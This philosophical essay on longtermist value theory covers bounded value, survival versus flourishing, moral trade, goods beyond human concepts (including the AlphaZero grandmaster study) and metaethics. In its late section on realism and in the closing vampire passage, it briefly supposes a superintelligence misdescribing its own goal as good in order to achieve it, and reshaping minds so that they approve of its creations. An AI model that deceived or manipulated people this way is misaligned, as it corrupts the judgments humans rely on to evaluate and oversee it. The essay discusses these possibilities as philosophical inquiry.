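Another way to make common-sense utopia count as mostly great is to limit the value of the difference humanity makes, regardless of what exists elsewhere. The limit must be low, since a high one would make the view almost linear again. Forethought objects that such a view can prefer a stochastically dominated option. For example, suppose aliens are equally likely to have filled no galaxies or ten with flourishing life.

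| | If aliens have filled none | If aliens have filled ten |
|---|---|---|
| Plan A | Humanity adds 10, total 10 | Humanity adds 10, total 20 |
| Plan B | Humanity adds 21, total 21 | Humanity adds none, total 10 |

Suppose there is an even chance that 0 or 10 galaxies will flourish whatever we do. Plan A adds 10 flourishing galaxies in either case, for a total of 10 or 20. Plan B adds 21 if there would otherwise be none and nothing if there would be 10, for a total of 21 or 10. Plan B is clearly better for the universe, because it has the same chance of 10 galaxies and an even chance of 21 instead of 20. But someone who values adding x galaxies at x/(x + 10) would choose plan A, which has an expected value of 0.5, over plan B, which has only 0.34.

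These theories must also combine goods and bads, such as happy lives and miserable ones. They can apply a limit to each separately and then subtract, or subtract first and apply one limit to the result. Suppose x units of good have a value of x/(x + 1), and bads follow the same curve with a minus sign. A future with ten units of good and one of bad is worth 10/11 − 1/2 = 0.41 with separate limits, but 9/10 = 0.9 with a joint one. A future with five units of good and no bad is worth 0.83 either way, so it ranks above the larger future with separate limits and below it with a joint one.

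At a cosmic scale, separate limits on goodness and badness make bads extremely important. Suppose that common-sense utopia is halfway to the limit on goodness, and that one star's worth of suffering is halfway to an equal limit on badness. A civilisation fills all 10<sup>22</sup> stars within reach and devotes just one to suffering. Its goods are worth almost 1 and its bads −0.5, so it falls just short of being mostly great. The same fraction of the world's wealth, which MacAskill puts at $400 trillion, is about four-millionths of a cent. If the limit on badness were larger, even less suffering would be enough. Raising both limits would make the view less sensitive to suffering, but common-sense utopia would then be far below the ceiling again.

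A low joint limit avoids this and is easygoing, but has its own problems. Suppose a future contains a million galaxies of suffering and just enough happy galaxies to cancel them out, so its value is zero, the same as extinction. Adding a common-sense utopia around one star would then make that future mostly great. On this view, extinction may also be preferable if badness has no limit, or a very large one. If the worst future is 10,000 times as bad as the best is good, a 0.02 per cent chance of the worst outweighs a 99.98 per cent chance of the best.

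| Theory | What a mostly-great future requires |
|---|---|
| Linear | Nearly all resources, put to nearly the best use |
| Limit on the value of the whole universe | Usually the same |
| High limit on what humanity adds | The same |
| Low limit on what humanity adds, with separate limits on goods and bads | Almost no bads |
| Low limit on what humanity adds, with a joint limit | A modest surplus of goods over bads |

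Forethought concludes that only the last kind is easygoing, and that it is not very plausible. But the table leaves out theories about proportions. Someone might care about the average quality of the lives humanity creates, and think that no life could be much better than the best human one. On that view, the size of a civilisation hardly matters, and one bad star in 10<sup>22</sup> barely changes the average. The view avoids this kind of fussiness, but it has other serious faults. For example, adding miserable people can raise the average if everyone else is more miserable.

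### Where the Saturation View fits

Forethought published this classification eight months before its draft of the Saturation View, which limits the value of each type of experience. The placement that follows is an inference from the two texts.

The view has separate limits on good and bad for the whole universe, but since distant civilisations matter only if their experiences resemble ours, the size of the universe alone does not make it linear. What matters is how much of the landscape of possible experiences humanity could fill. Suppose there are trillions of trillions of types to fill, and that getting halfway for one of them takes trillions of trillions of trillions of copies, as Forethought imagines in an illustration. Getting halfway for the whole landscape would then take about

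10<sup>24</sup> × 10<sup>36</sup> = 10<sup>60</sup> experiences.

The earlier estimate of 3 × 10<sup>58</sup> digital lives comes to about 10<sup>68</sup> experiences if each experience lasts a second. On these numbers, a civilisation could get halfway to the ceiling with a hundred-millionth of the starlight within reach, but only if its experiences covered almost the entire range. Common-sense utopia would contain some 10<sup>28</sup> experiences over five billion years and would get only a tiny fraction of the way there.

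One bad star would not ruin such a future. But if the civilisation also used a hundred-millionth of its resources to create suffering as varied as its joys, it could lose about half of the value available, assuming equal limits on good and bad. Under the Saturation View, a future's value therefore depends heavily on variety and, at that scale, on avoiding even a small share of varied suffering. To do well, a future needs far fewer resources than it would under a linear view, but far more variety than a common-sense utopia requires.

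### Survival or improvement

These theories disagree about what people trying to help the long-term future should work on. They could make it more likely that humanity survives, or they could make the future better if it does. MacAskill calls these surviving and flourishing. If S is the probability of avoiding a near-worthless future this century, and F is the average value of the future given that humanity avoids one, then

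expected value = S × F.

MacAskill's illustration uses an S of 0.8 and an F of 0.1, which he says are close to his own views, giving an expected value of 0.08. Making survival certain would raise this to 0.1, a gain of 0.02. Making every surviving future as good as a best feasible one would raise it to 0.8, a gain of 0.72, which is 36 times as much. Raising F from 0.1 to 0.125 would do as much good as removing all risk to survival.

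A low ceiling reverses the comparison. The last row of the table shows the result if most surviving civilisations would reach 90 per cent of the best feasible value because the ceiling is easy to approach.

| Chance of survival | Value given survival | Gain from perfect survival | Gain from perfect flourishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 0.02 | 0.72 |
| 95% | 5% | 0.0025 | 0.9025 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.0001 | 0.9801 |
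| 80% | 90% | 0.18 | 0.08 |

In general, perfect survival adds F(1 − S) and perfect flourishing adds S(1 − F), so perfect survival adds more whenever F is greater than S. Someone who puts the chance of survival at 80 per cent should consider survival the bigger problem only if they expect surviving futures to achieve, on average, more than 80 per cent of the best feasible value.

Estimates of F are very uncertain. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) reports that MacAskill once put F below 1 per cent, raised it to nearly 10 per cent after hearing some of the essay's arguments, and settled on 5 to 10 per cent.

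These calculations measure how much the future could improve, not how much anyone can do to improve it. MacAskill considers this the strongest argument against his position, and claims only that work on flourishing is in the same range of priority as work on survival. Removing a tenth of the risk to survival would add 0.002, and so would raising F from 10 to 10.25 per cent. It is hard to say which would be easier. People can often identify a specific danger, such as an engineered pandemic, and try to prevent it. To raise F, they have to find a change that will last a very long time and know that it is an improvement. Promoting one theory of value, for example, could lower F if that theory turned out to be wrong.

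Two other considerations favour flourishing. It may be more neglected than survival, since almost everyone has selfish reasons to avoid a catastrophe. *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, the post that launched the series, points out that even altruists concerned with the future tend to focus on survival. A world that only just avoids extinction is also likely to be badly coordinated, so its future may be worse than average. If the worlds saved reached only 5 per cent of the best feasible value, perfect survival would add 0.01 instead of 0.02.

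### Uncertainty about which theory is right

Few people are certain enough about ethics to act on only one row of the classification. Forethought considers someone who gives equal credence to three theories: one with no limit on goodness or badness, one with limits on both, and one with a limit only on goodness.

| Future | No limits | Limits on both | Limit on goodness only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best feasible | 1 | 1 | 1 |
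| Common-sense utopia | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst feasible | −1 | −1 | −10,000 |

If one simply averages across the columns, common-sense utopia scores

(0.0001 + 0.8 + 0.8) / 3 ≈ 0.533.

By this method, common-sense utopia would be exactly as good as a 53.3 per cent chance of a best feasible future, with extinction otherwise. It therefore counts as mostly great, even though it is almost worthless under one of the three theories.

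But the method assumes that the step from extinction to a best feasible future matters equally on every theory. Multiplying every value in one theory's column by 1,000 would not change what that theory recommends, but it would greatly change the average.

This matters when choosing between two options. The safety-focused option gives a 90 per cent chance of common-sense utopia, a 5 per cent chance of a best feasible future and a 5 per cent chance of extinction. The upside-focused option gives a 70 per cent chance of a best feasible future, a 20 per cent chance of extinction and a 10 per cent chance of the worst future. The next table applies four common scales to the numbers above. Each row uses different units, so values can be compared only within a row.

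| What the theories agree on | Safety-focused | Upside-focused |
|---|---|---|
| The distance from extinction to the best future | 0.53 | −333 |
| The distance from the worst future to the best | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| The distance from the worst future to extinction | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| Whatever each pair of theories seems to share | 167 | 1,667 |

In the first row, the theory with no limit on badness dominates the average. It scores the upside-focused option at about −999, because a 10 per cent chance of the worst future counts as −1,000. The second and third rows compress that theory's scale by a factor of thousands, so the upside-focused option comes out narrowly ahead.

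The last row follows a method that Forethought describes. The worst future gets −10,000 on both theories with no limit on badness, because they treat suffering in the same way. The best future gets 1 on both theories with a limit on goodness, because they treat good futures in the same way. The best future must then be worth 10,000 on the theory with no limits. That theory now dominates the average and strongly favours the upside. Common-sense utopia scores 1 on it and 0.8 on the other two, so all three give similar scores to good futures on a modest scale and different scores to much larger ones.

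Forethought also considers a statistical method that adjusts each theory so that a typical difference between futures counts equally under all the theories. By this method, the two options are nearly equal, with safety slightly ahead.

Choosing the scale is itself difficult. Forethought rejects the methods behind the first three rows because they depend on how large the universe happens to be. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the affectable universe was more than a billion times larger than they had thought. For someone using the first method, this discovery would have made any fixed number of lives a billion times less important under the unlimited theory. It seems absurd for a theory to lose influence over ordinary decisions because there is more to gain elsewhere.

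Forethought tentatively concludes that unlimited theories should have more influence when every option is better than extinction. MacAskill's possible reply is that someone with an unlimited theory, before knowing what the world was like, would gladly give up influence in our world for influence in worlds where people could create far more value, perhaps infinite amounts. The conclusion also relies on averaging the theories, which anyone who rejects fanaticism already has reason to avoid.

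### Trade between moral views

People with different theories could instead divide the universe between them. Suppose most people think a common-sense utopia is close to the ceiling, while a small minority holds the total view. Forethought suggests that the majority could take the Milky Way and the minority every other galaxy within reach. The majority would have far more than it needed, and the minority would give up only one galaxy in 20 billion.

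Even groups that want the same resources can sometimes share them. One group might care only about bliss and another mainly about wisdom, and they could create beings with plenty of both. Groups could also trade because some care more than others about nearby stars, or about getting resources soon. Forethought expects advanced AI to make such deals easier by finding good bargains and enforcing contracts between parties who do not trust each other.

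Trade would help much less between two groups with linear views. Each group wants nearly every galaxy used for its own exact purpose, so neither can give up many without losing much of what it values. A bargain may even be harder when the two views are superficially similar. Two groups that value worship but disagree about which god to worship have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist.

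If the correct view is linear, much therefore depends on how many of the people competing for galaxies share it. Forethought guesses that people with the right altruistic aims might be ten times as common among those with linear preferences as in the whole population. If they made up 0.1 per cent of the population, they would make up 1 per cent of those competing for galaxies. With equal bargaining power and no shared projects, they would get about 1 per cent of what they wanted.

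Great wealth might not make people more generous. Some would want galaxies as collector's items, or ever more shrines to themselves. Forethought estimates that the world's billionaires could earn about $800 billion a year without reducing their wealth. They give away about $50 billion a year, or 6 per cent of that amount.

Threats could also destroy the gains from trade. If Bob cares about animals and Alice does not, Alice can threaten to mistreat large numbers of them unless Bob gives her what she wants. If some people carry out such threats, the future will contain deliberate suffering. On theories with separate limits for goods and bads, even a tiny share of resources used this way could prevent a mostly-great future. Forethought thinks that if nobody carried out value-destroying threats, trade could bring about a mostly-great future on every type of view it considers except the linear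 ones. It therefore recommends trying hard to prevent threats, even if this requires considerable sacrifice, and devoting a small share of resources to views that take little to satisfy.

Trade can only help views that someone with power holds. If a few people controlled everything, the correct view might have no one to bargain for it. A majority could also ban something it cares little about but a minority values enormously. The timing of the bargain also matters. Today, many people would give up any claim to distant galaxies in return for a long, comfortable life. Once they had that life, galaxies might be the only thing left for them to want.

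## Whether some goods lie beyond human concepts

The futures compared so far were good or bad in ways people already recognise, such as happiness, freedom and variety. But the best feasible future might owe most of its value to something nobody has thought of. A civilisation could then do well by every familiar measure and still miss most of the value it could have had.

In "The Ideal", the sixth chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), G. E. Moore allows that the best possible state of things might be "entirely composed of qualities which we cannot even imagine". He reasons that the value of a whole need not equal the sum of the values of its parts. Humour is good, for example, but a joke in the middle of a funeral march would make the march worse. The best whole may therefore leave out some good things, perhaps even all the ones we know.

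Moore thought nobody had a right to assert that the best state of things is unimaginable, because people cannot compare the values of things without having those things in mind. So he confined his search to known goods and concluded in *The Ideal* that the best of them are personal affection and the enjoyment of beauty.

His argument shows that the best world might contain neither of these, but it gives no reason to think there is anything better. He is too strict, however, in ruling out the claim that there is. People born deaf cannot imagine music, yet they have good reason to believe it is valuable because they can see what it does for people who hear it. Some kind of indirect evidence might also support a belief in goods that no human can imagine.

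### The chimpanzee analogy

A century after Moore, Bostrom (2003), in *Transhumanist Values*, offered indirect evidence of this kind. His argument has three premises:

1. The ways of thinking, feeling and living open to human beings are a tiny part of those that physics permits.
2. Some of the others are extremely valuable.
3. Humans may be unable to understand some of these, much as chimpanzees are unable to understand human ambitions, philosophy and relationships.

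If all three are true, there may be great goods that people cannot properly understand.

There is good evidence that human life covers only a small part of what is possible. Some animals perceive by sonar or sense magnetic fields, and Bostrom sees no fundamental obstacle to a mind that perceives radio signals. But a small share of the possibilities could include most of the valuable ones. For example, only a tiny share of the possible strings of a million letters are readable, but that share includes all the good books of that length.

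Bostrom supports the idea that there is value outside the human sphere by pointing to human faculties, such as a sense of humour and the appreciation of music, that each make a whole family of goods available. People evolved these faculties because of how their ancestors lived and reproduced, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if they had evolved every faculty worth having. This is a good reason to expect some unknown goods, but not to expect them to be better than the known ones. Bostrom claims only a "serious possibility" that something very precious lies outside the human sphere.

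The comparison with chimpanzees is the weakest part of the argument because humans, unlike chimpanzees, have language. A more capable mind could try to explain its life to us, even though nobody can explain philosophy to a chimpanzee. Bostrom accepts that finite sentences of human language might be able to express every concept such a mind has. He compares the difficulty to picturing a 200-dimensional sphere, or to reading every book in the Library of Congress and remembering it all.

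The sphere shows how much people can do without being able to picture something. In an ordinary ball, about 3 per cent of the volume lies in the outermost 1 per cent of the radius. In a 200-dimensional ball, the share is

1 − 0.99<sup>200</sup> ≈ 0.87, or 87 per cent.

Anyone who knows some algebra can check this, even though nobody can visualise the ball, but a chimpanzee can do neither. The gap between chimpanzees and humans is therefore poor evidence that humans could not form concepts of a superior mind's goods.

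Language helps much less with recognising that something is good. Someone who had never heard music could read a complete account of what happens in a listener's brain during a Bach fugue without learning that the fugue was beautiful. Bostrom's argument supports two of the four ways in which human concepts might fall short: people might fail to imagine something, and they might fail to see that it is good or how good it is. It does not support the claim that they lack concepts for it.

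### Limits built into the mind

Other philosophers have argued that humans could never form concepts of some things. Colin McGinn calls a mind "cognitively closed" to something if its ways of forming concepts could never lead it to grasp that thing. He suggested that human minds are closed to whatever property of the brain explains consciousness. Hofweber notes that it is unclear whether McGinn means that people could not represent the explanation or only that they could not understand it. The same distinction applies to goods, since people might be able to state correctly what makes some life good without understanding why.

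In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), Thomas Nagel imagines people who permanently have the minds of nine-year-olds. If they were the only people in the world, general relativity would still be true, though none of them could understand it. If one of them guessed that there were truths beyond them all, he would be right. Nagel argues that ordinary adults could be in the same position relative to some higher kind of mind.

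Nagel's example of nine-year-olds avoids the problem with chimpanzees, because nine-year-olds can talk. But real nine-year-olds can grow up and learn relativity, and the children in his example never do only because he stipulates it. The example therefore doesn't settle the disputed question of whether adults face a similar barrier.

Hofweber sets out further arguments for such a barrier. Human minds evolved to deal with stable, medium-sized objects, so there is little reason to expect our minds to be suited to understanding all of reality. And if people could think every truth, the range of one species' thought would exactly match the facts of the universe, and it would be surprising if that match were due to luck.

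He also proposes a test for whether a truth is beyond humans in principle. Suppose an alien knows the truth and speaks perfect English. If humans lack only a name for some object, the alien can supply one, just as people today can refer to Socrates because earlier people passed on his name. It might also supply a word for an unfamiliar property. But it could not supply a missing form of thought. People who could only say that an object has a property would have no way to say that one thing happened because of another. Humans may lack another such form.

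The test also shows that people can express a good without understanding it. If the alien described its life as "vellic", people could repeat that vellic lives are good, and they might be right. They would have a word for the good without being able to imagine it, see why it is good or say how good it is.

If there are inexpressible facts, it is puzzling that nobody seems to run into one. Hofweber explains this with a comparison to whole numbers. A being that knew only the whole numbers, and could only add, subtract and multiply them, would always get another whole number. It would never come across ½, even though there are fractions between all the numbers it knows. Human thought may be closed in a similar way. When people can think of an event, they can usually think of its cause and explanation too, so they are never led to anything outside their concepts.

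The same could be true of goods. If people only combined and extended the goods they know, they would find more goods of familiar kinds, even if many unfamiliar kinds existed. Their failure to find unfamiliar kinds would then be weak evidence that none exist.

In *Intellectual Humility and the Limits of Conceptual Representation*, Hofweber (2018) argues that this possibility calls for humility in metaphysics but not in ordinary inquiry. By the same reasoning, a philosopher describing the best possible world has to take inexpressible goods into account, but a doctor comparing two treatments can ignore them.

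### The case against inexpressible facts

Donald Davidson rejected the idea of concepts entirely beyond our own. In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, he ties sets of concepts to languages, so that people share a conceptual scheme if they can translate each other's languages. A scheme beyond ours would then belong to a language we could not translate. But he argues that we recognise an activity as language by interpreting it, so evidence that we could not interpret it would also be evidence that it was not language.

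Davidson thought this argument too quick, since it makes being translatable part of what it means to be a language. His longer argument was that to say speakers of an untranslatable language have a true account of the world, we would need an idea of truth that did not depend on translation, and he thought we had none. *Davidson on the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (2011) adds that he rejected partial failures of translation as well as complete ones. He held that to interpret anyone, we must assume they are right about most things. When they say something odd, we can then attribute it to a different concept or to a different opinion, and nothing determines which is correct.

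Nagel regarded Davidson's position as a kind of idealism, the view that reality depends on minds. *Thomas Nagel's view that Davidson is an idealist* describes this idealism as the thesis that if something exists, it must be possible for someone with a mind like ours to conceive that it exists. Nagel's example of people who permanently have the minds of nine-year-olds is a good reply. One of them could use Davidson's argument to conclude, wrongly, that nothing was beyond their understanding.

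Davidson's argument also does not apply to experiences that nobody puts into words. There may be something it is like to be a bat, even though bats have no language to translate. The argument therefore counts against the claim that some concepts are beyond us, but not against the other three failures.

Hofweber gives a different argument against inexpressible facts, based on how people talk about facts, and ultimately sides with it over the opposing arguments. Most philosophers assume that a phrase such as "that snow is white" refers to a fact that exists whether or not anyone can express it. Hofweber thinks such phrases do not refer to anything. In one of his examples, his daughter wants a unicorn, so she wants something, although there are no unicorns. Here "something" only generalises over the ways of completing the sentence "She wants …" and does not pick out an object.

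In the same way, he argues, "every fact is expressible" generalises over sentences in our own language. It amounts to an endless list of claims: it is expressible that snow is white, it is expressible that grass is green, and so on. Each of these claims is true, so the general claim is true. He concludes that aliens might have better spaceships than ours, but they could not know any fact that we cannot express.

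This looks like a trick, since the permanent nine-year-olds could make the same argument in their own, poorer language. Hofweber compares the suspected trick to claiming to own everything while counting only one's own possessions. He denies doing this, because he thinks there are no further facts to leave out. He accepts that aliens might outdo us at something resembling knowing truths, but insists that it would not be truth.

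That concession matters more for goods than for Hofweber's own subject. If aliens could have something like knowledge that we could never share, it might be extremely valuable whether or not we call it knowledge. Hofweber also says his claim is about truths and need not apply to feelings. So even if he is right, there may be experiences of great value that no human can imagine.

He leaves the underlying question open, describing it as largely empirical because it depends on how people actually use language. He has since defended the view at greater length in *Idealism and the Harmony of Thought and Reality*. In a review of the book, Eklund (2025) describes it as resting mainly on a linguistic argument. That argument relies on a disputed theory about the grammar of "that", so it would be unwise to rule out unknown goods because of it.

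### Lives that nobody can evaluate yet

For people choosing among futures, what humans cannot think yet is a more immediate problem than what they could never think. In *The Disconnection Thesis*, Roden (2013) defines posthumans as descendants of humans or of human technology that have changed enough to live and reproduce outside human society. These could include artificial minds. He argues that some posthumans might be so different from us that we could not tell whether their lives were worth living.

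He suggests two ways this could happen. A mind spread across many linked machines might have experiences but no sense of being a single self, so it might be unable to see itself as having a life that could go better or worse. Human ethicists often ask whether a being can suffer or can choose its own way of life, and it is unclear how the second question would apply to such a mind. Alternatively, a group of connected minds might share their thoughts directly and give up language. They might then no longer have beliefs and desires of the kind that sentences can express.

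This leads to what Roden calls the posthuman impasse. People have a responsibility to consider whether the beings their technology might produce would have good lives, but they may be unable to do so.

Roden does not think posthumans would be beyond evaluation in principle. He argues that because humans have no fixed essence, there is no fixed set of things they cannot understand. The technology that created posthumans might also create intermediate beings who could think like both humans and posthumans and act as interpreters.

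The argument from essences proves too much. Squirrels have no fixed essence either, and with enough alterations their descendants might understand economics, but economics would still be beyond squirrels. If people had to become a different kind of being to appreciate some good, their successors could appreciate it, but it would still be beyond human concepts. Interpreters would help only if they could explain the good to people who had not changed.

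Roden's more modest claim is easier to defend. The important features of posthuman life might emerge only as the technology developed, so nobody could work them out in advance. Nineteenth-century logicians, for instance, could not have foreseen how computer programming would change the world. Once posthumans existed, people could study them. Roden concludes that people have an interest in creating posthumans or becoming posthuman themselves, because they could then judge what such lives are worth.

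The obvious objection is that the result could be disastrous. Roden replies that a rule against any technology with uncertain long-term effects would forbid almost everything, including giving up a technology. He thinks a reasonable rule would require some evidence of harm, but he says this evidence would not be available until the change was about to happen, which might leave little time to prevent it. His argument supports the claim that we cannot now tell whether some lives are good, but it gives no reason to think we never could.

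### Concepts people can still acquire

People often learn to think about things that were once beyond them. Roden points out that nobody is born able to calculate with very large numbers, but people can do it once they learn long division. Nagel, who defended permanent limits on human thought, also warned against assuming that every present gap is permanent. In *Conceiving the Impossible and the Mind-Body Problem*, Nagel (1998) describes his position as close to McGinn's "but without his pessimism". He thinks that to understand consciousness, people would need a way of looking at a brain and seeing it as tasting chocolate, which he calls inconceivable "at the moment".

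Past success in acquiring new concepts gives some reason to expect more, but the sample is biased because the history of ideas includes only concepts that people were able to acquire.

A more capable mind might give people a concept they could not have found themselves, and they could then build on it. In Hofweber's comparison, a being that knew only whole numbers could never reach ½ by itself, but if someone gave it ½, it could go on to reach 1½, 2½ and many others. Researchers have tried something like this with chess concepts.

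### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

AlphaZero is a Google DeepMind program that reached superhuman strength at chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts that the program used and humans did not, then tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions (*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, 2025).

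AlphaZero represents each chess position internally as a long list of numbers. The researchers searched for patterns in these numbers that were consistently stronger in the line of play it chose than in lines it had considered and rejected. They treated each pattern as a possible concept and put it through two tests:

- **Teachability.** They trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated the concept, and checked whether it then did better on new examples. This stage eliminated 97.6 per cent of the candidates.
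- **Novelty.** They kept a concept only if patterns from AlphaZero's own games accounted for it better than patterns from human games did. This eliminated another 27.1 per cent of those that remained.

Fewer than 2 per cent of the candidates passed both tests.

Each grandmaster then studied three or four concepts, with four puzzles for each. They first tried to solve the puzzles unaided, then saw AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. The researchers never named or explained the concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

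| Grandmaster | Solved before teaching | Solved after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. But eight gains, three ties and two losses with a net gain of 11 puzzles imply a standard error across concepts of at least 0.3. The average gain is still nearly three times that, so luck alone probably doesn't explain it, but the result is less certain than the reported standard error suggests.

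The grandmasters may also have improved for reasons other than learning the concepts. The second set of puzzles may have been easier, or seeing AlphaZero's solutions may have prompted them to look for stranger moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities and call the study a proof of concept. A comparison group that practised on unrelated AlphaZero puzzles would have helped to separate these explanations. The researchers did make that comparison when they taught the weaker version of AlphaZero, which learned more from examples of a single concept than from random positions.

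One puzzle illustrates what the grandmasters were learning. The grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the centre of the board. AlphaZero first moved it further forward, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then brought the bishop back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance exposed Black's king just enough for White to give up the queen, the most valuable piece, several moves later and come out ahead. Without that advance, the sacrifice would have lost.

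Strong players already know about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens, but the way AlphaZero combined such ideas surprised the grandmasters. One called a plan from the same group of puzzles "not natural". In Hofweber's comparison, what they learned may be like the product of some very large whole numbers that nobody had thought to multiply, rather than anything like ½.

An earlier study, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found that the program had developed many human chess concepts without seeing a human game. Minds with very different designs can evidently arrive at the same concepts when they work on the same problem. This is weaker evidence that human concepts could describe a superior mind's goods, because such a mind might face very few of the problems humans face.

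The teaching study is relevant to only one of the four failures, the lack of a concept. It suggests that people can learn some concepts from a machine even when nobody can put them into words. It does not indicate how many concepts people cannot learn, because the researchers selected teachable ones and tested only 13 on humans. People might still be able to learn the rejected candidates, since the researchers never tried to teach them to anyone.

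The study also provides little evidence about whether people could recognise an unfamiliar good. Chess players agree on what counts as winning, so a grandmaster baffled by one of AlphaZero's moves can play the position out many times and see whether the move leads to more wins. There is no agreed result for checking a baffling posthuman way of life.

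## Whether goods beyond our concepts would count as good

Suppose a superintelligence fills a galaxy with something no human can conceive of and reports that it is supremely good. Whether anyone could check the report depends on what would make it true, and philosophers disagree about what makes even ordinary things good.

### Good whatever anyone thinks

If moral realists are right, value could extend far beyond human concepts. The report could then be true even if no human could ever see why, just as relativity would be true even though Nagel's permanent nine-year-olds could never understand it.

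A realist still needs a reason beyond the machine's intelligence to believe what it says is good. Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* defends a version of Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. Anyone who thinks some goal is an exception must believe that a highly motivated human society, with vast resources and a million years to work, could not design an efficient machine that pursued it. Armstrong deliberately leaves moral realism aside, so a realist can accept the thesis and still expect a superintelligence to discover moral truths, as it would discover truths of physics. But a machine that knew what was good might pursue a different goal, and might call that goal good if doing so helped achieve it.

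Smith (1989), in *Dispositional Theories of Value*, defends a view on which reason and motivation would not come apart like this. An act is right if the agent would desire to do it after reasoning by certain valid principles, which hold for every rational creature. One might be that if someone is in pain and you can relieve it, then relieving it is desirable, other things being equal. If such principles exist and also cover outcomes, a superintelligence that reasoned by them would want what a human who reasoned equally well would want. (Armstrong's efficient machines need not be rational in this richer sense.)

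Smith thinks moral disapproval makes no sense without such principles. Someone who loves Leningrad does not think a Berliner who prefers Berlin is mistaken. But Smith does not claim to have shown that the principles exist. If they don't, Smith would prefer to fall back on a relativist theory. People might then disagree with a superintelligence about its creation without either side being mistaken, as with Leningrad and Berlin.

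### What people would want to want

Other philosophers think value depends on us, but not on what we want today. Lewis (1999), in *Dispositional theories of value*, proposes that values are exactly the things we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions. To value something in this sense is to desire to desire it, as Nolan (2021) explains in *What Would Lewis Do?*. A smoker who craves cigarettes but wishes the craving would stop desires them without valuing them. Conditions are ideal when a person has full imaginative acquaintance with the thing.

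Bostrom applies the theory to posthuman life and suggests that some posthuman goods may already be values for us because of our current dispositions, even though we lack the senses or intelligence to appreciate them. A dry sugar cube is likewise soluble even if nobody ever puts it in water. Some human ideals may therefore lie outside what human bodies and brains allow, so exploring posthuman life would not mean giving up human values for alien ones.

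On this theory the superintelligence is right if we would want to want its creation once we were fully acquainted with it. Its own approval matters only as evidence about ours, unless it counts as one of "us". Lewis says that the definition leaves open who "we" are. According to Nolan, the answer may depend on how widely people share the relevant dispositions, and in the limiting case a speaker speaks only for himself. Egan (2012), in *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value*, calls this a recurring problem for such theories, because people might respond to the same thing differently. Lewis did not think the theory quite implied that different things would have been values if our dispositions had been different, but he admitted that "it comes too close for comfort".

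### Value that starts from human values

The philosopher Nicholas Agar holds that experiences which members of one species properly value may have no value for members of another. He also holds that people should judge enhancements of human abilities by human standards. On a strict version of this view, something no human could conceive of would have no value for humans.

In *Destiny and Desire*, Blackford (2021) doubts that human standards are so uniform or restrictive. People vary greatly in what they value beyond a few basics such as security and love of kin. Many dislike the limits of human life, and valuing things as a human being does not require anyone to value remaining human.

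But Blackford also denies that people must serve goods they cannot understand. Ted Chu's book *Human Purpose and Transhuman Potential* urges humanity to create "cosmic beings" and treats human happiness as a great goal only insofar as it serves that larger purpose. Blackford asks why anyone should adopt such a goal unless it serves, at least indirectly, some value they already have. A realist would answer that the goal could be worth adopting even if nobody cared about it, but Blackford doubts that this idea is coherent.

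Yudkowsky's essay *Value is Fragile* (2009) can look like a defence of the strict view. It claims that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shape it have a "detailed reliable inheritance from human morals and metamorals" (metamorals are roughly the standards people use to revise their morals). Yudkowsky imagines a mind with nearly every human value but no dislike of repetition, which might replay one highly optimised experience for the rest of time.

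Yet Yudkowsky would welcome a civilisation that traded in "unimaginable goods" and whose people lived lives he could never understand. He thinks the future will look like that if things go right. But he rejects the hope that a mind with goals unrelated to ours would bring it about. Telling an improvement from mere change requires a criterion, and he thinks the one we would want exists only in human brains.

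The essay is mainly about how a good future could come about, and a thing's origin seems a poor explanation of what makes it good. If aliens with no connection to humanity made exactly what our descendants made, it would be odd to call one wonderful and the other worthless. Descent from human values is better understood as evidence that a thing would meet human standards. This reading brings Yudkowsky's position close to Lewis's, and both raise the question of how much a mind can change before its approval is no longer evidence of what our own standards would approve.

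### Judges who have to change

In *Utilitarianism*, John Stuart Mill proposed that the better of two pleasures is the one preferred by all or almost all of those who have experienced both. He used this test to argue that it is better to be a dissatisfied human than a satisfied pig. In his view, a pig that disagreed would do so because it knew only a pig's life. Critics have pointed out that no human has known a pig's life either. A competent judge of posthuman goods would need to have lived both as a human and as a posthuman, and becoming posthuman might change which goods the judge prefers.

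In *Becoming a Vampire*, the first chapter of *Transformative Experience*, Paul (2014) imagines that you have one chance to become a vampire. All your friends have already done it. They say that life has a meaning it never had before and that they would never go back, but they cannot explain why to a human. Paul thinks it would be suspect to rely on their word alone, because they now have the preferences of vampires. Paul calls the problem "doubly serious", since people know neither what the experience is like nor how it will change what they want (quoted in the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of the book).

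How much the friends' testimony is worth depends on what they would say if vampire life were worthless. Suppose you start out thinking it equally likely to be wonderful or worthless, and that 99 per cent of vampires would praise a wonderful life. If the bite also makes 95 per cent of them praise a worthless one, hearing a vampire's praise should raise your confidence only to

0.99 / (0.99 + 0.95) ≈ 51 per cent.

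If only 10 per cent would praise a worthless life, the same testimony should raise confidence that the life is good to 91 per cent. A superintelligence able to redesign minds could presumably make them approve of almost anything, so their approval would be weak evidence unless people knew how it had changed those minds.

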